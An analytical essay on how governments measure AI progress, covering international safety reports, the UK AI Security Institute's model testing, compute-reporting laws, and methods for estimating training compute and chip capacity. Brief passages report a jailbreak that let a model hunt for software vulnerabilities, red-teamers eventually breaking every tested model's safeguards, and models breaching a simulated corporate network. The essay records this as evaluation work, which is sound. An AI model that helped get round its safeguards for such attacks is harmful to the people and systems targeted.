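The International AI Safety Report gives governments an overview of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Independent experts write it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and participating countries have representatives on an expert advisory panel. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back it. The report makes no policy recommendations, so each government has to work out what the evidence means for its own rules.

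Writing on the first International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out 55 days later, on 29 January 2025. OpenAI announced its first test results for o3 in December, too late for the main text, so Bengio had to add a note about them to the finished report. The yearly schedule causes a longer delay. Just before the next edition appeared in February 2026, the newest evidence in the first was 14 months old. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about elevenfold in 14 months.

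The editors responded with two shorter reports, called Key Updates, in October and November 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that an annual report could no longer keep up. Models that reason before answering had gone from new in January to routine by October. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.

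These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a government that used only training compute to decide when to reassess would have had little warning of them. A Key Update is faster than the full report mainly because it covers less, and the editors aimed to keep the same standards and expert input.

The second full report came out in February 2026. A new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its Preliminary Report on 1 July and has a mandate to report every year, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. Bengio also co-chairs this 40-member panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. A fuller report should follow in 2027. Governments therefore have two regular overviews, and if both keep to their current months, the longest gap between reports will be about seven months instead of twelve.

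Even that delay is long enough for benchmark scores to go out of date. Bengio and colleagues put the best result on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, at about 25% in October 2025. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, writes that the UN report gives a rise from 19% to 88% in one year. The two reports may not use the same version or section of the benchmark, but a difference in versions is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

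Dates and qualifications can also get lost when other people repeat a synthesis. The UN report states that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, in The Indian Express, first describes this as around 75% of "global AI computing capacity", with no year, and quotes the full sentence only later. A reader who stops at the first version would take the figure as current and global, although the data were at least six months old and covered only known clusters.

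A figure stated as a minimum is safer to repeat because growth can't make it false, though growth does make it less informative. For example, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's figure of at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week.

### One figure from end to end

When Bengio and colleagues presented the first Key Update, they cited a study in which the best AI systems' time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. They didn't name the study, but it is almost certainly METR's. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released that August, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

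The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) is a web page that introduces and links to the Key Update. The department marked the page as updated on 1 June 2026.

| Date | Event | Days since GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which METR has already tested | 0 |
| 15 October 2025 | The first Key Update and the Australian page appear | 69 |
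| 3 February 2026 | The second full International AI Safety Report appears | 180 |
| 8 May 2026 | METR lists Claude Mythos Preview | 274 |
| 1 June 2026 | The department marks its page as updated | 298 |

METR's evaluation caused no delay, and the editors added the figure to the synthesis within 69 days. Most of the lag built up afterwards, while the Key Update stayed online unchanged.

By 1 June METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least seven times its earlier estimate for GPT-5. Part of that difference comes from METR's change of task set, which also raised its estimate for GPT-5. On the same task set, the ratio was closer to four or five.

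The Australian page contains no time horizon. It says that AI systems are getting better at acting autonomously, which was true in October 2025 and still true in June 2026. Only a reader who followed the link and took the two-hour figure as current would have been misled.

The update date could easily lead readers to make that mistake. The department's page for the newer report, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), has the same update date, so the department may have changed several pages at once on 1 June without reviewing the evidence. That page also gives its publication date as 3 February 2025, apparently an error for 2026. The older page mentions the Key Update of November 2025 but not the full report of February 2026, so a visitor arriving from a search engine might not learn that newer evidence existed.

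### From synthesis to decision

The Australian case has no final stage to measure, because nothing on the page connects the two-hour figure to a decision. This is a common difficulty. Timing the step from synthesis to decision requires knowing which figure an official used and when, and a minister's announcement or a finished law rarely includes either. Comparing publication and decision dates isn't enough, because the official may have had the evidence earlier or relied on something else. There is no good estimate of how long this stage usually takes. A decision that requires new legislation must also wait for the legislature.

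Some decisions can be timed because they responded to a particular model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-citizens from using Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos, citing their cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

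Officials had no time to wait for a synthesis, and they probably didn't need one. They were responding to a specific weakness in one product, and they would have learned little about it from a general trend.

Anthropic disputed the significance of the evidence, though, calling the jailbreak narrow and saying that it gave attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. Anthropic and the government then worked on a system to detect and block such attempts, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. The government had taken three days to impose them and took another 18 to lift them. Anthropic asked for a shared framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which would let officials agree on the criteria before the next emergency.

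## How public bodies obtain their estimates

A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can test models itself, require developers to report what they know, or use figures from outside research groups. Many governments combine these methods because each provides different data at a different speed.

| | Own testing | Required reporting | Outside research groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Training compute, planned training runs, risk assessments | Trends across many developers and years |
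| Earliest data | Before release, if the developer gives access | Before training ends | Usually release day or later |
| Who can check it | Officials and the developer | The regulator | Anyone, where the data are public |
| Usual cause of failure | A developer withholds a model | A government repeals or doesn't enforce the rule | Developers stop disclosing, or the group runs short of staff |

### The case for government measurement

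Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should do much of this work themselves.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how accurate a face-recognition system is. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to see what is changing. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested several companies' computer vision systems and found that their performance varied with people's gender and skin type. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits and propose that governments test such systems continuously. Governments could then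 compare trends across different uses of AI. For example, if AI for attacking computer systems were improving faster than AI for defending them, governments could spend more on cyber defence.

A single measurement gives only a level estimate, so a government that wants a trend has to monitor.

Five years later, some premises of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal have held up much better than others. They began from the claim that governments lack timely, detailed information about AI, and that convening experts is too slow and ad hoc to supply it. This still looks right. In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had just asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, which is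 an ad hoc way to gather information. But he also had a written briefing from the UK AI Security Institute, which did not exist in 2021.

They also assumed that the AI field already produces much of the data governments need. Researchers published openly and measured progress on standard benchmarks, and an analyst could work out a model's training compute from its paper. Benchmark scores are still plentiful, but leading developers now disclose much less about training compute. They also increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, as the institute warned Burnham in its briefing, which Inc. Russia summarises.

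Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote to their proposal that governments would analyse commercially available systems and seek no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer gets. But by September 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so a foreign government with an ordinary customer's access could not have tested it.

How far governments can prepare for new capabilities depends on how predictable progress is. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that technologies spend years in research before they affect society, and that scaling laws (formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and training compute) give a rough idea of systems nobody has built yet. Progress has been fairly predictable in direction but not in speed. The institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling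 every eight months, then revised the doubling time to under five months by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Proponents of doing the work inside government argued that it would connect the results to policy, train expert officials and reduce dependence on third parties. Whittlestone and Clark feared that a government might set up a measurement body that had little contact with decision-makers. Britain seems to have avoided that. The institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the next day he quoted their letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The letter may not have caused that decision, but it clearly reached him. The institute still depends on third parties, because it can test closed models only if their developers cooperate.

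Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored their advice, companies would deploy harmful products that governments had no tools to address, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and uninformed lawmaking, and private interests would fund measurement that suited them. These predictions are hard to score because some governments did act. The sudden US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 resemble the hurried response they had in mind. But lawmaking has been slow. There were still no new laws eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight in September 2026, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. Developers publish measurements of their own progress, but governments can also turn to METR and Epoch AI, neither of which sells AI models.

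### Testing models

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 by the end of 2025. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, about 25 months after testing began. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

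A government tester can run experiments that would be difficult or risky for outsiders. In one, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for a virology task. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also has experts try to break models' safeguards. They needed about 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months earlier, though they eventually succeeded with every system they tried.

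To estimate trends, the institute usually runs each task ten times per model, averages the success rates and plots the best result so far against the model's release date. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025.

The institute acknowledges that its methods may underestimate AI's abilities. It often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for the task), gives it less computing power during the test than it could use, and doesn't always build custom software around it. For some models released before 2025, the institute also tested a later, possibly improved version but plotted the result at the original release date. This may make early models look too strong and the progress since then look slower than it was.

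Outsiders can check very little of this, because the report leaves out the names of models and companies, and the institute keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the government will use the findings in policy decisions and in daily contact with AI companies, but it doesn't name a decision based on them.

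The first edition covered models released up to October 2025, so its newest data were about two months old when it appeared. The institute promised regular editions but had apparently not published a second by 1 December 2026. Meanwhile it has released separate posts, including one in May 2026 on how fast cyber abilities are improving. These posts are more current than a yearly report would be, but each covers one subject, so readers can't use them to compare trends in, say, biology and cyber as of the same date.

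Tests can be out of date before anyone uses them. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulation of the computer network of a company with sensitive research. When the institute first used the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in, and the newer model needed just over five hours with no human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute treats the result as a minimum because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before and may be capable of more. But the simulated network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the test doesn't show how well a member of the public could use them to attack a defended company.

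A test that models solve the first time it is used also does not measure the rate of progress. The institute could run older models on Zero Energy to find out when the ability appeared.

### Losing and regaining access

The institute depends on voluntary agreements to test closed models. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that within a month Anthropic twice declined to submit a model.

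Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Before Politico's report, de Zoete had told the committee in his letter that the institute still tested models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", including GPT-6 Astra before its release.

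That reassurance is less useful to someone who wants a trend. The institute's charts plot the best result so far, so if the missing model is the strongest one, the line stays flat until another model catches up. Readers could mistake the loss of access for a slowdown in AI.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and any that accept will depend on the same agreements.

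Developers can't withhold open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters. According to a summary on its website, the AI Security Institute found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government without access to any closed model could therefore use open-weight models to learn roughly what frontier models could do some months before, at least on cyber tasks. This is a useful fallback, but a lag of four to seven months is long in a crisis.

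The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It publishes evaluations of individual models. In late 2024 it and the British institute released joint results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each within about a month of the model's release. In September 2025 it compared three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. These are measurements in Whittlestone and Clark's sense. To estimate a trend, a reader would have to combine them and allow for changes in the tests.

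By October 2026 the British institute was working with a US body that its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is apparently the same centre under another name. Zvi's *AI #190* lists its move to the White House that month. Anyone following the centre's results over time will need to search under three names.

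### Requiring developers to report

A legal duty to report can give a government information about a model before it is finished. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Developers reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

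The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy use, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This applies to most general-purpose models below the threshold too. The Commission could therefore, in principle, assemble a better series on training compute than any outside group has. But the Act doesn't require it to, and confidentiality rules limit what it could publish. It does have to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, so outsiders could at least count those models.

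These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine a developer that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be liable just for refusing a request for information. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, which matters because the developer calculates the compute figure itself.

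Outside estimates can help the Commission decide whom to ask. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at EU level. Suppose an outside group estimates that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer has not notified the Commission. The panel can raise an alert, and the Commission can demand the developer's own number. The Commission can also classify the model as posing systemic risk without waiting for a notification.

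The United States tried something similar under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on the largest training runs and computing clusters, and on the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had issued a final rule.

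| Rule | What developers report | How often | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models that pass or will pass 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training runs above 10^26 operations, clusters above 10^20 operations per second, safety-test results | On an ongoing basis | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
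| Proposed Commerce Department rule | Current activity above similar thresholds and plans for the next six months | Quarterly | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Took effect 1 January 2026 |

Quarterly reports would have suited training compute well, since a three-month-old estimate of its level is too low by a factor of only about 1.5. The section on planned training runs would also have let officials look ahead. The proposal's weakness was that it relied on an executive order, which a president can cancel in a day, whereas repealing the AI Act's duties would take new EU legislation.

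The Californian reports are narrower, since developers summarise their risk assessments and need not give a compute figure. But they also cover models that companies use but have not released, which customers cannot test. Developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

Some developers now want federal requirements. In November 2026, Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments and to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The objection is partly justified for evaluators and audits, which cost a company about the same whatever its size. It is much weaker for reporting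 training compute, because the developer of a very large model already needs that number for its own planning.

The British institute wants to help the industry agree on good practice and says it does not seek to mandate requirements. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That would end the reliance on developers' goodwill, but Britain would have less bargaining power than the EU because a developer loses less by leaving a smaller market.

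### Relying on outside research groups

Even the British institute, which is the world's best-funded government-backed AI body according to Business Standard, borrows figures and methods from others. When it studied whether larger models are more persuasive, it used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the closed models, whose developers keep the true amounts secret. It also took its method for calculating the time horizon on cyber tasks from METR.

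The institute's Trends Report used outside data to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. The estimated gap was about four months based on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores and eight months based on METR's tasks, which the institute treated as an upper bound. The institute suggests that the estimates may differ because companies trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. If it had used only one supplier, the institute would have had no particular reason to doubt that supplier's estimate.

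International bodies depend on outside groups at least as much. The UN scientific panel's figure of 75% for the American share of known AI computing power probably comes from Epoch AI, whose 2025 dataset of 500 AI supercomputers gives about the same share. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance. If Chinese clusters are more likely to be missing, the true American share is lower. Every official document that repeats the figure would then overstate the American share, and a reader who saw it in several of them might mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

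Estimates from outside groups are easier to check than those from government testers. Epoch AI publishes its data and methods, so a sceptical official can look up the individual clusters or models behind a trend, though not details that developers never disclosed.

Public bodies also face a risk when AI companies fund the organisations that supply their estimates. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report's editors have cited, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI conceded in January 2025 that it should have been more open about this. It had held some problems back from OpenAI to check for unfair advantage, and the arrangement doesn't prove that any score was inflated, but an official comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's would have wanted to know about it. METR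 has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It remains a small organisation, and governments that followed its time horizon chart waited from May to November 2026 for an update.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed a mixed system, in which governments set the questions and keep the main datasets while outside researchers do some of the work. A government with its own copy of the data could carry on if a supplier closed or changed its priorities. Its officials would also understand the figures well enough to notice a mistake. The arrangement would not give governments access to facts that only developers know.

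*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, drew on three years of its research and on figures from developers about work inside their companies. By Anthropic's count, Claude did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

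Officials can't combine these two figures, because one is a share of tasks and the other is an amount of work. The Anthropic figure was also about three months old when Burnham received it, and it described something that had grown from almost nothing in the previous six months. METR's assessment offers a partial check, but only on Anthropic.

The directors acknowledged that many of the statistics came from developers' internal estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. They believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read this passage to the committee, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes it. The institute plans to propose voluntary standards for how developers disclose their use of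 AI in research. If companies adopted common definitions, officials could compare developers' figures, even if they still had to take them on trust.

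## Estimating training compute and cost from incomplete disclosure

Outsiders have two standard ways to estimate a model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, calls them the parameter-based approach, which works from the model and its data, and the hardware-based approach, which works from the machines that trained it.

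The parameter-based estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which makes 6 in total.

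The hardware-based estimate is

C = n × t × p × u

where n is the number of chips, t the training time in seconds, p each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the chips actually achieve in training.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

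6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the other method, Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours, which already combines n and t and comes to 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Meta gave a utilisation of 38–43%. At 40%:

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 16% higher, which is close enough for almost any policy purpose. The difference may arise because Meta's chip-hours include restarts or later stages of training, when the chips probably did less useful work per hour.

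Both formulas are easy to misuse. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so entering the total would make the estimate about 18 times too high. With the hardware formula, the usual mistake is to use the chip's speed rating for the wrong number format. An H100 is rated twice as fast for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so using the wrong rating changes the estimate by a factor of two.

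### How the errors combine

Suppose Meta had published none of this, and analysts knew only roughly what hardware it had. They might guess 12,000 to 16,000 H100s, 60 to 100 days of training and a utilisation of 30–45%. The lowest values give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest give 6.2 × 10^25. The high estimate is 3.3 times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 1.7.

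That range is wider than it needs to be, because three independent guesses are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The usual way to combine independent errors is to take the logarithm of each input's range, square the logarithms, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. This narrows the range to a factor of about 2, from 2.4 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An official could safely conclude that the model had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but not that it had used more compute than a rival model estimated at 3 × 10^25.

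The inputs for closed models are usually much vaguer than this. Epoch AI grades its confidence in its estimates, and it defines the three main grades as allowing for errors of up to about a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction. The table applies these margins to an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Grade | Error allowed, either way | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 |
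| Likely | 10× | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 30× | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |

A regulator could be fairly sure that this model had reached the EU threshold only if the estimate had the top grade. A growth rate estimated from many models can still be accurate if such errors go in both directions, but the largest training run at any date is a single model, so errors in its estimate can't average out.

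### What developers stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, then the leading language model, reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so anyone could use the first formula to estimate its training compute at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training compute.

| Model | Release | What the developer disclosed | Estimated FLOP |
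|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Parameters, tokens and training compute | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | None of the inputs | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Types of chip, but not how many or for how long | 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | The inputs to both formulas | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Size of the cluster and rough comparisons with earlier Grok models | 5 × 10^26 |
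| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None of the inputs | No estimate |

Erben and colleagues found the same lack of disclosure when they studied reasoning models. Only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute among them. Much of the researchers' guidance to the Commission therefore rests on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees.

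Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950, but coverage is thin where regulators most need it. In its published list of training compute estimates, the latest closed model is Qwen3-Max and the latest closed frontier model is Grok 4. The list has no estimates for six of the main closed models that followed Grok 4: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

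The count of zero out of six may be too low, since the full database may hold newer estimates. Even releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee that its training compute can be estimated, because the formula also needs the number of training tokens. A table of models that Epoch AI extended to mid-2026 marks the open-weight GLM-5.2 as unverified and gives no compute figure for it.

Missing data on recent models can hide a change in growth. Suppose the largest training runs grew 5× a year until Grok 4, and nobody could estimate any frontier model after it. A line fitted to the data in November 2026 would still show 5× a year, whatever had happened since Grok 4. If growth had slowed to 2× a year, the largest run would by then have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and if it had sped up to 10×, about 1.1 × 10^28. The published rate would be the same in both cases. So would its confidence interval,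 which reflects only the scatter of the models in the fit.

The same secrecy can look like steady growth in one chart and a slowdown in another, depending on which models analysts include. Developers of smaller models still disclose more than the leading developers do. A series limited to the five or ten largest models excludes these smaller models, so it stops gaining data points. A series of all notable models includes them, and they pull the average down.

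### Chips, buildings and money

Developers disclose so little that analysts increasingly track what developers buy and build. Chip sales are the broadest source of this evidence. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes a database, last updated on 24 November 2026, that draws on financial reports and company disclosures. In outline, an analyst splits a chipmaker's quarterly revenue among its products, then divides each product's revenue by its typical price to estimate the number of chips sold.

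Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The ratio for Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Counting chips alone would miss a lot of the growth in computing power. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

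Growth in the computing power sold each quarter fell from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5×. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull in sales between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

An older Epoch AI page, still online, gives a growth rate of 3.3× a year since 2022 for the total stock of computing power, rather than for each quarter's additions. That period includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth should gradually slow towards that rate, as it seems to be doing. The stock tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and grew 2.6× in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end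 of 2025.

Export-control officials want to know where chips went, which sales figures don't show. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Trade records can also hint at smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so a gap this large justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

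Large data centres are hard to hide, so Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track their construction, power supply and likely computing capacity. Estimating computing capacity from power is the weakest step, because it depends on which chips are inside. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a gigawatt runs roughly 700,000 of them. Colossus 2 reaches 1.5 million H100-equivalents on about the same power because it has newer chips. An analyst who assumed the wrong chip generation would get the capacity wrong by a factor of two.

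This method can still produce estimates where companies publish almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of that of Colossus 2.

Company spending is the third indirect source. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending grew 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. If the amount of computing each dollar bought also grew 1.49× a year, Anthropic's computing power grew about 6× a year and OpenAI's about 4.5×.

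These rates are some evidence about the missing training runs. They are close to 5× a year, so the two companies could have kept up the old trend without giving training a larger share of their computing. The hardware also exists to keep up the trend, which would put the largest model at roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in about 77 days at 40% utilisation.

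Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers' requests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which gives companies a reason to move chips from training to serving customers.

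### The Inference Performance Index

Answering users' requests, known as inference, also places different demands on chips than training does. During inference, a chip may spend much of its time fetching data from memory or waiting for other chips. When it does, its peak FLOP per second is a poor predictor of how many requests it can handle. On 9 November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index as a way to compare chips that accounts for memory and communication as well as raw speed.

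The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while running AI agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context already stored in memory and that the model processes about 1,000 new ones. Under these conditions, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight of its older H200s, a much bigger advantage than the difference in their peak speeds.

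The growth rate of AI computing capacity depends heavily on how capacity is measured. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold by the same quarter a year earlier. Their capacity for agent work grew 4.6× (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the agent capacity but half of the peak computing power.

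The estimates did worse in a test on a real model, Kimi K3, where GB300 chips achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate is still right. If only Blackwell chips fall short, perhaps because their software is less mature, actual growth could have been as low as 2.9×. The published range doesn't account for this, since it reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies bought.

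Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year before, less than the 4.6× growth of the whole stock. Moving from the GB300 to the coming VR200 should bring a gain of about 2.2×, compared with 8× for the earlier step from the H200. Extending growth of 4.6× a year into 2027 would assume that this one-time 8× gain repeats.

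### Computation that the total leaves out

Even a perfect count of training compute is now less informative to officials than it used to be. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind describes how other methods have since become more important.

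The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It can greatly improve a model with little compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable starting point. The essay's guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain, however, comes from o1 thinking for longer before it answers.

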